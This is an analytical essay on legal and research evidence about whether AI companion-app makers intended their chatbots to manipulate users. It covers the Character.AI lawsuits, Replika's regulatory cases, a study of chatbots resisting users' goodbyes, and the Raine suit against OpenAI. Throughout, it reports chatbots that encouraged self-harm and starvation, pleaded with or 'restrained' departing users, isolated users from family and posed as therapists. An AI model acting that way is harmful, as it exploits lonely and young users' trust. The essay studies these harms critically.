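On 8 January 2026, the day after the parties told the Florida court about their agreement, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders. It was the first chatbot-harm case brought by a US state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Coleman accuses the defendants of deceiving consumers about the app's safety and exploiting children's data, and is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation of the state's consumer protection act. The founders' state of mind could therefore affect the size of the penalty, although "wilful" has more than one meaning in law.

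Kentucky had an advantage over Garcia because the company had already given the state confidential documents. Coleman's lawyers quoted several of them in the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) but blacked out the confidential passages in the public version, including some next to statements about how the company tracks use by age group and how easily minors can open accounts. If staff wrote to one another about keeping unhappy children on the app, the blacked-out passages might quote those messages.

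Coleman filed the unredacted version on 7 October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several disturbing chats from 2025 and a user's complaint to the company, but no internal document about engagement. In one chat, a user was unhappy with their appearance, and a bot insulted them and recommended starvation. In another, a bot encouraged someone who was thinking of self-harm. Horwitz adds that it is unclear how these chats came about. In October 2026, after the company had added safety measures, a reporter could not reproduce the behaviour (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*).

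If genuine, chats like these are strong evidence that the app was unsafe but poor evidence of a plan to keep people using it. A company that wanted a user to come back would have no reason to want its chatbot to call her ugly and tell her to starve. Some of the messages in Garcia's complaint fit such a plan better. The Daenerys character told Sewell to "stay faithful to me" and to ignore other women's interest in him. But a jealous queen in a romance would also say this, and a model trained to play such characters would produce it whether or not anyone hoped it would keep him on the app.

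Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, five days after the unredacted filing. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. On 14 October, a group of 40 attorneys general, including Coleman, asked the bankruptcy court to protect users' private chats in any sale. Their investigation had identified "potential" violations of consumer protection and privacy law, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to the court's approval. The founders had returned to Google in 2024, and a sale would not establish what they knew in 2022.

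### What the founders learned at Google

The Kentucky Attorney General argues that Character.AI's founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, knew the app could exploit users' trust and manipulate them. The argument begins with their work at Google, where De Freitas helped develop Meena, an early chatbot, and both men were principal engineers on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In February 2022 they and other Google researchers published a paper on LaMDA that discussed the risks of such systems and set safety objectives for them. The Attorney General argues that the founders had not finished the work needed to meet even those objectives when they launched Character.AI seven months later.

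In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, another Google engineer, said publicly that LaMDA showed signs of sentience, the capacity to feel. Google disputed this and fired him. Kentucky argues, without claiming Lemoine was right, that if a chatbot could convince a Google engineer that it had feelings, the founders must have realised what one could do to a lonely teenager. The state also alleges that they knew Google had held LaMDA back because of unresolved safety concerns.

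The order of events in Kentucky's complaint cannot be right. The state says the founders learned of the Lemoine affair, saw Google refuse to release LaMDA, and then left and "immediately founded" their company. But elsewhere in the complaint it dates the company to 2021, before both the affair and the paper, so neither could have influenced their decision to leave Google. This weakens the case less than it might seem, because conscious disregard depends on what the founders knew when they released the app in September 2022, and by then both the paper and the affair were public.

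Dupré reports in *Before Google Was Blamed for the Suicide of a Teen Chatbot User* that Google, citing safety, refused to release a chatbot the founders had built there, and that they left frustrated with what they saw as red tape. They therefore probably knew that Google had concerns, but it is harder to establish which concerns they knew about and whether they shared them.

The state's best evidence of what the founders knew and aimed at is an April 2023 podcast interview in which the host asked Shazeer why Google had not released LaMDA. He answered that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and that the decision depended on how much they were risking compared with how much they could gain. He said a startup could move faster, so he and De Freitas had decided to "build this thing and launch as fast as we can".

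Shazeer may have been describing a commercial risk to Google and not a danger to users. Google had an enormous business and a reputation to lose if its chatbot said something appalling, while a new company had almost nothing to lose. Kentucky also alleges that he publicly acknowledged that Google had considered the technology "too dangerous to release", which would be much more damaging. However, the state cites no interview for those words, and they do not appear in the answer it quotes. Shazeer may well have considered that a product that can say anything can say it to a child, but he did not say so in this interview.

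Kentucky also makes several of its other allegations about what the founders knew "on information and belief". It alleges elsewhere that they "knew or should have known" that children and other users were vulnerable. Lawyers often write this way to cover both possibilities, but the difference is important here because someone who should have known about a danger, and didn't, was only negligent.

### Purpose, knowledge or disregard

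Shazeer made his most quoted remarks in January 2023, on another podcast. He compared the work to chemistry in the days of alchemy, when people tried things to see what would happen. He said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". The passage quoted in the Kentucky complaint begins with "Character.AI is" in brackets, because the state's lawyers added those words, and the rest is joined by ellipses. Shazeer may have been talking about his own app or about language models in general.

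Garcia relies on a different remark. In her statement to a US Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she said that Shazeer had bragged that the app was designed not to replace Google but to "replace your mom". The table sorts the main items by the state of mind each would support if true.

| Item | State of mind it would support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The 2022 LaMDA paper set safety goals that the founders had not met | Conscious disregard | Whether they thought their app carried the same risks |
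| The founders knew why Google held LaMDA back | Conscious disregard | Whether the reasons they knew concerned users or Google's reputation |
| "Launch as fast as we can" | Conscious disregard | What safety work they did before launch |
| "Let people use it however they want" | Conscious disregard | Whether he had any serious danger in mind |
| "Replace your mom" | Purpose, to win users' emotional attachment | Whether he was joking, and whether he thought the attachment bad for them |
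| Human-like characters and a 12+ rating | Purpose, to attract people, including children | Whether anyone wanted to deceive or exploit them |
| Users' complaints after launch | Knowledge that some chats were harmful | Who read the complaints and what they did next |

Shazeer's remark "Let people use it however they want" does not sound like something a manipulator would say, because manipulators want something from their targets. He was describing the pleasure of releasing something without deciding what people should do with it. If he also knew that such a system could seriously hurt some of them, he was consciously disregarding a risk. The comparison with alchemy makes this worse, since an experimenter who does not know what will happen has more reason to be careful, but it does not suggest a plan to lead anyone astray.

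The remark alone does not even show carelessness about reasons. Klenk's careless manipulator must still aim to get people to do something, and someone who truly does not mind how people use his product has no such aim. A cynic would answer that the founders did not mind how people used the app as long as they kept using it. If so, and if they also did not care whether users had good reasons to stay, they would be manipulators in Klenk's sense. But the evidence for this has to come from how the company ran the app, not from the podcast.

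Kentucky alleges that Character.AI created new characters in response to demand and market trends so as to keep people, including children, on the app, and that it collected engagement metrics to improve its model and earn subscription revenue. Dupré reports that people who stopped using the app, including minors, received repeated emails tempting them back, which somebody must have set up. If true, these claims would prove that the company intended to influence people, but not that it chose manipulative means, because a bookshop also stocks what sells and emails its lapsed customers.

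Unlike the accounts published by Chai and Meta, the redacted complaint doesn't explain how Character.AI scored replies or chose between versions of its chatbot. It also contains little information about how much people used the app. Kentucky puts total use at more than 2 billion minutes a month, or about 100 minutes a month for each of 20 million monthly users. Garcia told the Senate that users average more than two hours a day. Both figures can be right only if a small share of monthly users open the app on any given day.

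Plaintiffs have a good reply to the charge that they have shown only that the company was hasty. Although Shazeer spoke of letting people do as they liked, the company chose what to offer them. It gave its chatbots human mannerisms and a voice, charged users for better chatbot memory, and allowed 12-year-olds to use them. Garcia argues that these choices were meant to hook children by having chatbots constantly mirror and validate their feelings and come between them and real people. Kentucky similarly alleges that the company intentionally designed its chatbots to simulate friendship, empathy and trust, knowing that they would attract and retain children, including some under 13.

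Few people would dispute that the company chose to make its characters lifelike. Kentucky alleges that the design also "intentionally deceives users into believing that the chatbot is a real person", and its main support is a set of app-store reviews from August 2024. Reviews can show that some users were deceived, but not that anyone intended to deceive them. A study of how companion apps, including Character.AI, respond when users say goodbye offers better evidence of emotional pressure, but it also doesn't establish why the chatbots responded as they did.

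Kentucky also quotes a line from what it calls the company's marketing, "Characters are good at pretending to be real". The state's own footnote traces the line to a help page for users who suspected that a real person was typing. On that page, the company was telling users that the characters only pretend to be people, not trying to pass them off as real. But Garcia said that one of the chatbots had presented itself to her son as a licensed psychotherapist.

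On the same podcast as the alchemy remark, Shazeer predicted that the app would be "super super helpful" to people who are lonely or depressed. Kentucky presents this as a false assurance of safety. If Shazeer meant it, his sincerity would be a defence under Noggle's definition. But the prediction also shows that he expected lonely and depressed people to use the app, so he could hardly claim that he hadn't thought about vulnerable users.

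Knowledge is easier to establish for the years after launch, because users wrote in. In March 2025 one user told the company's help centre that a chatbot had turned aggressive and told them to throw themselves off a bridge. An automated reply promised to look into it, so the email is weak evidence that any particular person knew. The number of users matters more. If one user in 100,000 had a seriously harmful conversation in a given month, which is an invented rate, that would be 200 people out of 20 million users. Executives who knew the rate could be practically certain that somebody would be hurt next month, even though the danger to any one user was tiny. Carmakers also know that some people will be hurt in crashes, but nobody thinks that they intend the crashes. They are judged on what they do to prevent them, which is why Kentucky devotes so much of its complaint to missing safeguards.

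Garcia testified that the companies "knew exactly what they were doing" and designed chatbots to exploit teenagers' vulnerabilities. She also accused them of "reckless disregard" for children's safety and said they had treated her son's life as "collateral damage", meaning harm that people accept while aiming at something else. These accusations of intent and disregard are compatible if they concern different results. The founders could have wanted users to become attached to the characters while ignoring the risk that attachment would injure some of them.

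If that is what happened, whether the founders were manipulators depends on the definition. Under Baron's definition, founders who wanted people to keep talking and did not care how their chatbots achieved it would be manipulators. Noggle's definition would also require that they thought the attachment was bad for users, and none of their quoted statements shows that they did.

### Characters that users write

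Users often write the personas on Character.AI, and anyone can create one by giving it a name, a description and some sample dialogue. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, the company also made many of the characters itself, and the app had more than 100 million characters in total by August 2025.

Suppose a student invents a jealous girlfriend character, and a lonely stranger falls in love with her. She tells him that his friends do not understand him, and he stops seeing them. The student wanted a dramatic story, and the company's engineers wanted a model that could play any part convincingly. Neither wanted to isolate the stranger, so on Noggle's definition nobody has manipulated him. For Pepp and colleagues, it matters why the app showed him this character. If the app promotes characters that people find hard to leave, and her jealousy makes her hard to leave, then it showed him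 a jealous character partly because jealousy keeps people like him using the app. In that case the app would be manipulative, even though the student wrote the character innocently and nobody at the company had read her description.

Kentucky gives the users' role little weight. The state says that characters "both generated by Character.AI and its users" were designed to entice children, but millions of users are unlikely to have shared one purpose. The claim is most doubtful for the characters from *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, which the state mentions without saying who made them. If users made them, the company's part was to leave them online. Character.AI says it removed Disney's characters after Disney demanded it. Leaving a character online while knowing that it attracts small children could show disregard or knowledge, but would not mean that the company created it.

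Kentucky's better argument is that the company controls everything except the few lines of description a user may write. The company chose the model, its training data and its safety filters, and the model generates every reply. The state makes this argument mainly to avoid Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The argument is strong on responsibility but weaker as evidence of intent, since a company can control a system without intending any particular sentence it produces.

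Authorship is also a problem for the defence. Goldman observes that the company's lawyers in Florida relied on users' right to receive speech, which let them avoid saying whose speech it was. Claiming the words as its own expression would have invited questions about what the company meant by them, and attributing them to users would have required it to explain why its own model had written them.

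The company is responsible for some decisions no matter who wrote the character. Its software suggested the character "School Bully" to a test user who had given an age of 13, and Garcia alleged that the characters the company featured most included supposed mental health professionals. In December 2024 the company announced that minors could use only characters that its trust and safety staff had reviewed. That was a sensible precaution, but once an employee has read a character's description and approved it for teenagers, the company can no longer say that nobody there knew what the character was like.

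### What the company and Google say

Character Technologies has mostly answered with legal arguments and safety measures. Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* reports that its lawyers in Florida called the chatbots a new technology governed by long-settled principles, and argued that Garcia was trying to impose liability for expressive content. AEI's *free speech or culpable conduct when role playing chatbots allegedly harm minors* notes that the company has described the app as a place to write stories and role-play. That would be an innocent reason for the human-like design, since novelists also want readers to care about people who do not exist, and this is not usually considered manipulation. The comparison is weaker when a 14-year-old is talking to a character who answers him by name at any hour, and weaker still when the character claims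 to be a therapist.

The company introduced its safety measures in stages:

- **October 2024:** On the day Garcia sued, it announced better detection of harmful messages, changes to the model for minors and a notice after an hour's use. It had already added a pop-up that directed users who mentioned self-harm to a suicide prevention line.
- **December 2024:** It limited minors to reviewed characters, stopped them from publishing their own, and strengthened the warnings that characters are not real people or qualified professionals.
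- **March 2025:** It gave parents a summary of how long their children used the app and which characters they talked to, but not what was said.
- **November 2025:** It removed open-ended chat for users under 18 and began checking ages in the United States.

The Record's *Kentucky sues Character.AI, alleging it harms children and violates data law* reports that, after the suit, the company said users' safety and well-being were its highest priority and that it had gone "much further than the law requires" in removing open-ended chat for minors. It also said it was disappointed that the state had sued after months of discussions. Kentucky says that children can still get in by entering a false birth date, and that a new feature called Stories shows minors romantic and violent scenes between characters. It also says the company could reverse its voluntary changes at any time.

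These measures are evidence about the company's later aims. A business that wanted only time on the app would not interrupt people after an hour, and one determined to hook children would not stop offering them its main product. But the company made most of the changes under the threat of lawsuits, and some of the most important came three years after launch, when the founders had already left. The changes are therefore weak evidence of what Shazeer and De Freitas wanted in 2022. A late safeguard is also not an admission of guilt. American courts generally do not allow plaintiffs to use later improvements as proof of earlier fault, partly because that would discourage companies from making them.

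A Google spokesperson told Dupré that Google and Character.AI were completely separate and that Google had "never had a role in designing or managing" Character.AI's model or technologies. In court, Google argued that it was only an investor and service provider. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google had later supplied technology and computing services. Conway allowed those claims to proceed, but the parties settled before anyone proved them. Kentucky did not sue Google, and treats Google's refusal to release the chatbots as the responsible choice, and one the founders should also have made.

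Dupré points to a paper that researchers at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, published in April 2024. They warned that chatbots could win people's trust through flattery and simulated empathy, that children were easier to manipulate than adults, and that a chatbot might persuade a user to take their own life. These warnings resemble the claims in the lawsuits that followed. But the paper appeared two months after Sewell's death and more than a year and a half after the app's launch, so it cannot show what the founders knew when they released the app. It is more relevant to what Google could have known four months later, when it paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired both founders back.

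## Replika and the goodbye messages of companion apps

Users write many of Character.AI's characters, so it is often unclear whose aims a character serves. Replika's case is clearer because one company, Luka, designs the companion, sells it to users and advertises emotional attachment as a reason to sign up. Luka plainly wants its users to become attached. Whether it is manipulating them depends on how it encourages attachment and what it believes the attachment does to them.

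### What Replika sells

A new Replika user creates a companion and decides whether it will be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, according to *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), a decision by the Garante, Italy's data protection authority. The decision sets out the answers Luka gave when the Garante asked how the app works.

Luka told the Garante that it kept romantic content behind a paywall, and for Italy it proposed a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content. Critics see this as charging lonely people for affection, while Luka said that a payment card helps to show that a user is an adult. Both could be true, and the paywall itself is not evidence for one over the other.

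*AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) cites a 2023 study which found that Replika's bots gave users "presents" and started conversations about confessing love. Some users became attached within two weeks. Chow adds that the bots have invented families and past relationships, and keep a "diary" of supposed thoughts and feelings.

Luka also said that it uses feedback from users to refine the model. Users can mark a reply with a reaction, such as "love", "funny" or "meaningless", and rate a conversation as happy, neutral or sad. The company removes names and other identifying details from short excerpts of conversation, then uses the excerpts and ratings to tune the model. If a declaration of love gets a "love" reaction, the model could therefore become more likely to make such declarations, even if nobody at Luka had asked for them. The company said it also uses this process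 to filter out inappropriate replies.

In early 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika. PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports that Kuyda, Replika's founder, gave safety as the main reason, saying that it was hard to make unfiltered models safe for everyone. Many users did not believe her, partly because Replika had advertised "NSFW pics" only a few months earlier. On 2 February the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, and Luka blocked the app in Italy. By the end of March, Luka had restored the feature for existing customers, telling the Garante that sexual conversations were open only to people who had been active users on 1 February.

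Luka took away a feature its customers were very attached to while a regulator was investigating the company, then gave it back to the users most likely to leave. Removing the feature suggests that Luka cared about more than engagement, but the investigation and the selective restoration weaken that inference. The episode is better evidence of what Luka could control than of its motives. If it could switch off one kind of conversation for some users and leave it on for others, it could probably have restrained other chatbot behaviour too, once it knew about it.

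### The complaint and the fine

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, to investigate Luka. Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) summarises their case. The groups accused Luka of promising therapeutic benefits without clinical evidence, misstating research and publishing testimonials from invented users. They also argued that Replika's human-like design deceives people into unhealthy attachments and makes them emotionally dependent.

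That summary mostly describes the design's effects on people, but the groups' spokesmen also described its purpose. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Chow that the bots were designed "to manipulate people into spending more time online". A vice president of Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns on AI policy, called Replika a platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

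The allegations vary in how much they would prove. Fake testimonials have to be made deliberately, so they would be strong evidence that someone meant to mislead the public, though about the product's benefits and not through the chatbot. The groups also allege that a Replika bot sends the user a blurred "romantic" picture, and that clicking on it brings up an offer of the premium version. Somebody designed that sequence to use the user's desire to make a sale. The tactic is crude, but the user can see what is for sale and why the picture is blurred.

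A more serious allegation is that the bots suggest upgrading at emotional or sexual moments in a conversation. Whether that timing is intentional depends largely on what triggers the offer. If the software makes the offer when it detects strong feeling, its designers chose to sell to people when their judgment was weak. If it makes an offer after every 20 messages, some offers will come at such moments by chance. The complaint to the FTC is a request for an investigation, not a finding, and Replika did not respond to Chow's requests for comment.

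The Garante announced in *AI*, a press release of May 2025, that it had fined Luka €5 million. It found that, as of 2 February 2023, Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no way of checking their ages. It did not find that Replika manipulated anyone, or that Luka wanted people to become dependent.

The Garante came closest to addressing the company's state of mind when it discussed children. It found that Luka had not assessed in advance the risks of minors using Replika, and that the app did not block users even when they said they were under 18. Luka had said the service was for adults only, so it almost certainly knew that children were a concern. This looks more like conscious disregard than ignorance, although the Garante did not use those terms. European data protection law requires regulators to consider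 whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine, but the Garante has withheld the passages on the fine from its published decision while Luka appeals.

### Whether an advertised aim can be manipulative

According to Chow, Kuyda told an interviewer that she hoped Replika would give lonely people a supportive friend who would always be there. If she sincerely thought this would be good for them, she was not manipulating them under Noggle's definition. On definitions that require hidden influence, the advertising is also evidence against manipulation, because the company states this aim openly in its app store description.

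Being open about an aim does not excuse every way of achieving it. Someone who hires a personal trainer to push her hard has agreed to some shouting, but that doesn't permit him to lie about her progress so that she buys more sessions. Similarly, a person who pays for a romantic partner on Replika has asked for tenderness, and perhaps a little jealousy, but not for the company to use tender moments to sell her things.

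Whether her agreement was informed also depends on whether what Luka told her was accurate. If the advertisements misrepresented the research on Replika's benefits, as the three groups allege, then some users chose the attachment because they believed something false about it. Luka would then have misled users about the benefits of becoming attached, even though it was open about wanting them to.

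Luka still has a reasonable defence. Many people want a companion who seems to miss them, and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. These users may be paying partly for a companion that asks them to stay a little longer. If this defence fully explained the pleas, people who receive them should stay because they enjoy them.

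### Twelve hundred goodbyes

Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School (not the De Freitas who co-founded Character.AI) tested this with two co-authors. They had noticed that people often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. Nearly a quarter of users of three companion apps did so. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, and the software can detect it.

The researchers tested six apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish (a mental-health and wellness app). In each conversation they exchanged four messages with the chatbot, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, or 1,200 in all. Two people separately sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed almost every time.

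PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none.

Two overall figures have been reported, 37% and 43%. The app-by-app counts support the lower one, with 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 (37.4%) across the five apps other than Flourish. Including Flourish lowers the share to 31%. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), announcing a talk De Freitas gave in August 2026, puts the overall figure at "over one-third", which fits 37%. The 43% comes from an earlier version of the work. The researchers have not explained the change, but leaving out Chai as well as Flourish gives 43.4%, so the earlier figure may have covered only four apps.

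The table lists the tactics, the wording the researchers later tested, and its effect. The shares add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have combined tactics.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Wording in the experiment | Average messages sent afterwards | Average seconds stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | "Goodbye and take care" | 0.23 | 16 |
| Leaving too soon | 34% | "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
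| Emotional neglect | 21% | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 55 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | 13% | The character grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | – | – |

Some of these tactics are much worse than others. A friendly host might say "You're leaving already?" to a guest, and few people would call her a manipulator. A chatbot that begs the user to stay, saying it needs her, or that refuses to let her go is harder to excuse. Those two tactics together account for at most 13% of the replies from the five apps. The 37% figure is therefore the share of replies with a certain kind of wording, some of it quite mild.

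### Why people stayed

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built their own chatbot, Jessie, on OpenAI's GPT-4. In the main experiment, 1,161 people chatted with it for 15 minutes and then sent a goodbye chosen from a short list. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's reply. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

Every tactic kept people in the chat longer than a neutral farewell did. The hint that Jessie had one more thing to tell them worked best. People who read it sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the neutral farewell. That is an increase of more than 14 times the neutral figure, the source of the much-quoted "14 times". The multiple is so large because hardly anybody wrote anything after the neutral farewell. People who read the hint stayed for about a minute and a half, compared with about 15 seconds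 after the neutral farewell.

The researchers then asked participants how they had felt on reading the reply, and tested whether those feelings could statistically account for the extra activity. Enjoyment and guilt could not. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear Jessie's one more thing. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after every tactic, but not the extra time, probably because annoyed people sent a quick retort, such as one participant's "Are you threatening me?", and left.

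The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after the chatbot used one of the tactics. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied politely, some of them reassuring the chatbot. Much of what an app would record as engagement in these conversations was people trying to leave without being rude.

These results count against the defence that users stay because they like to be missed. However, the participants had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier, and they said goodbye because the experimenters told them to. Someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might feel more guilt, or more pleasure. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, found that curiosity kept people chatting just as effectively after five minutes of conversation as after 15, but no participant had the kind of relationship that Replika's long-term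 users describe.

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an invented app and said how they would react. Their average intention to stop using the app, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 when the chatbot pleaded that it needed the user, and 74 when it grabbed the user's arm. When the chatbot hinted at one more thing, the average was 43, not meaningfully different from the neutral farewell. People were also more willing to see the company sued over the pleading and the grabbing. The hint, which kept people on the app longest, lost the company almost no goodwill, even though participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell.

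The researchers' summary gives the sample as 3,300 nationally representative US adults, but the three samples total 3,458, and only the last two were nationally representative. These discrepancies don't change the results much. A more important limitation is that all three experiments ended within minutes, so they cannot show whether a chatbot's pleas to stay bring users back the next day.

The HBS AI Institute also reports that curiosity had less influence on people who thought the message was meant to manipulate them. This fits the view that manipulation works best when it is hidden. It also gives a company that wants users to stay longer a reason to prefer a tactful hook to an open plea.

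### Tactics that could make money

A chatbot's plea to stay is one of a broader set of tactics. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, defines these as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to form and maintain relationships, to get them to act in the product's interest instead of their own. The researchers drew examples from interviews and diaries of people in romantic relationships with AI, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and a researcher's test conversations on Character.AI. They found seven tactics and suggested how each could earn money.

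| Tactic | Example | How it could earn money |
|---|---|---|
| Baiting | The chatbot accuses the user of not really loving it | The argument uses up the free messages |
| Isolating | It suggests that family or friends will not understand | The user depends on a service that charges for access |
| False intimacy | It treats an ordinary remark as a brave confession | Subscriptions, and personal details for targeted advertising |
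| Endless coaxing | It ends each answer with another offer or question | More advertisements, and messages beyond the free limit |
| Asking for care | "Don't abandon me" | Virtual gifts, and paid time to comfort the chatbot |
| Excessive praise | It tells a user that giving up easily is a strength | Subscriptions from people who like to hear it |
| Gaslighting | It makes a user doubt that she needs her medication | Paid access to advice she no longer trusts herself to do without |

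Some of these links come from users' experience. One person told Hiniker and colleagues that arguments with a chatbot quickly used up the free allowance, "and then you have to pay". Others are speculation about what a company could do, such as offer a premium companion who shares her deepest secrets.

Such links are very easy to find, and they show at most that a company has an incentive. Hiniker and colleagues think a company could profit from a chatbot that agrees with everything the user says, and also from one that contradicts her until she doubts herself. If nearly any behaviour could make money in some way, a particular behaviour's potential to do so is weak evidence that someone chose it for that reason. In one conversation, a Character.AI chatbot advised a user to hide their pills from their parents, and advice like that is far more likely to get a company sued than to help it sell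 subscriptions.

Hiniker and colleagues do not claim that everything they found was planned. They expect that developers could build new patterns deliberately, or that the patterns could emerge as by-products of training for revenue that nobody examined closely. They recommend that companies never optimise for engagement or attachment, because doing so would reward clinging and false intimacy whatever the designers intended.

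### From a pattern to an intention

Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200 attempts, so its true rate is very probably below 2%, which shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. The Harvard researchers took this as support for their assumption that what an app is designed for, wellness or retention, affects how it behaves. That is plausible, but the result doesn't show that the other five companies designed their chatbots to plead with users to stay. Flourish probably differs from them in other ways. For example, a wellness app has little reason to let its chatbot play a possessive lover.

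The pleas could have come from at least four places. Models train on novels and film scripts, in which people often protest when someone they love gets up to go. Role-play is another possible source, since the reply in which the character grabs the user's arm puts the action between asterisks, as role-players do. Tuning on users' ratings or on conversation length could have favoured replies that people answer. Or somebody could have written an instruction to keep people talking.

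For the audit, the researchers chose at random among popular characters shown on the screen on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, so some of the pleas may have come from a character's description. That explanation is weaker for Replika, where the researchers created a new companion each time and still found the tactics in 31% of replies after only four messages. Whatever produced them was part of Luka's standard product, though it could have been an instruction, the ratings or the model's training text.

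Chai had the lowest rate of the five, which is the most surprising result because its developers openly selected replies for engagement. If training for engagement reliably produced pleading, Chai should have been near the top. One app is not enough to settle the question, and the researchers reached Chai's chatbots through a programming interface, which may not have selected replies in the same way as the app. But the result is a reason for caution about inferring a company's methods from how its chatbot behaves.

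The mix of tactics also looks odd for a deliberate plan. Hinting at one more thing kept people longest and did not make them want to quit, but it appeared in only 16% of the manipulative replies. Pleading and restraint, which people resented most, appeared in about a third. A company that had tested its goodbye messages for retention would probably have ended up with the opposite mix. The models seem more likely to have picked up this pattern from fiction and human conversation. However, real users who are fond of their companions may respond to pleading differently from strangers in an experiment.

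The pattern proves little by itself, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 20 out of 100 companion companies tell their chatbots to plead with departing users, and that 18 of those 20 apps do so. Suppose that 48 of the other 80 apps also plead because of training data, role-play or tuning. The pattern then appears in 66 apps, of which 18 had the instruction. Finding it in an app therefore raises the chance that the company gave the instruction from 20% to only 27%. The chance would rise much further if pleading were rare in apps without the instruction.

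Companies hold most of the better evidence. A chatbot's standing instructions would show whether somebody told it to discourage goodbyes. Engineers could remove those instructions and send it the same goodbyes again. If it still pleaded with users to stay, they could compare the model before and after the company tuned it. Pleas that became common only after tuning would point to the tuning rather than the original training data. Testing a cheerful character alongside a jealous one would show how much the pleading depends on the role the chatbot plays.

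None of these tests would establish what people at the company knew or wanted. For that, an investigator would need the records of A/B tests, the measures staff used to choose the winning version, and their messages about the results. A chart of minutes spent after a goodbye would be especially revealing, since a company has little reason to make one unless it wants to keep people who are trying to leave. The FTC has authorised its staff to legally compel makers of AI companions to disclose how they generate replies, test for harm before and after release, and approve characters. The Garante has opened an inquiry into how Luka trained Replika's model and assessed the risks.

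The Harvard researchers left open how the behaviour arises and whether designers know how common it is, but their work makes it harder for companies to claim ignorance. Before 2025, a company could truthfully say that it had never looked at how its chatbots responded to goodbyes. Anyone at the five companies who has since read the figures knows what the chatbots were doing. If a new audit found the same rates in the same apps, it would still not prove that anyone had asked for the pleading, but those companies could no longer say they had failed to notice it.

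## Raine v. OpenAI: memory, personality and the rules on self-harm

It is hard to trace a chatbot's goodbye message to anyone's decision, but Matthew and Maria Raine's case against OpenAI involves decisions that are better documented. OpenAI publishes rules for how ChatGPT should behave, and it changed the ones on self-harm twice in the year before the Raines' son died.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He killed himself on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's law firm, Edelson PC, in October 2025, describes how ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to draft a suicide note. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he let people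 see, and added, "But me? I've seen it all". When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so that somebody would stop him, it urged him not to leave one.

The lawyers also say that OpenAI's software detected 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, but OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation. ChatGPT's memory included that Adam was 16 and had called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline".

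If the figures are right, OpenAI could have found out about Adam. But a program calculated the scores, and having them in a database does not mean an employee knew about him. Some of the figures are also ambiguous. The 1,275 mentions would include any referrals to a crisis line. The last photograph Adam uploaded got a self-harm score of zero, which looks more like failed detection than indifference.

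### Five features and their alleged purpose

The lawyers allege that OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model Adam used, with features "intentionally designed to foster psychological dependency". They list memory, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. The lawyers support this claim about intent mostly by describing what the features do and inferring what OpenAI wanted.

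The Raines' evidence on memory is that OpenAI switched it on by default, and that it stored Adam's values, beliefs and influences, which ChatGPT used to write replies that would appeal to him. OpenAI's stated purpose was to make ChatGPT "more helpful as you chat". A default setting shows that a company wants people to use a feature, but it doesn't by itself show an intent to manipulate them, since companies also switch on ordinary tools like spell-checkers by default.

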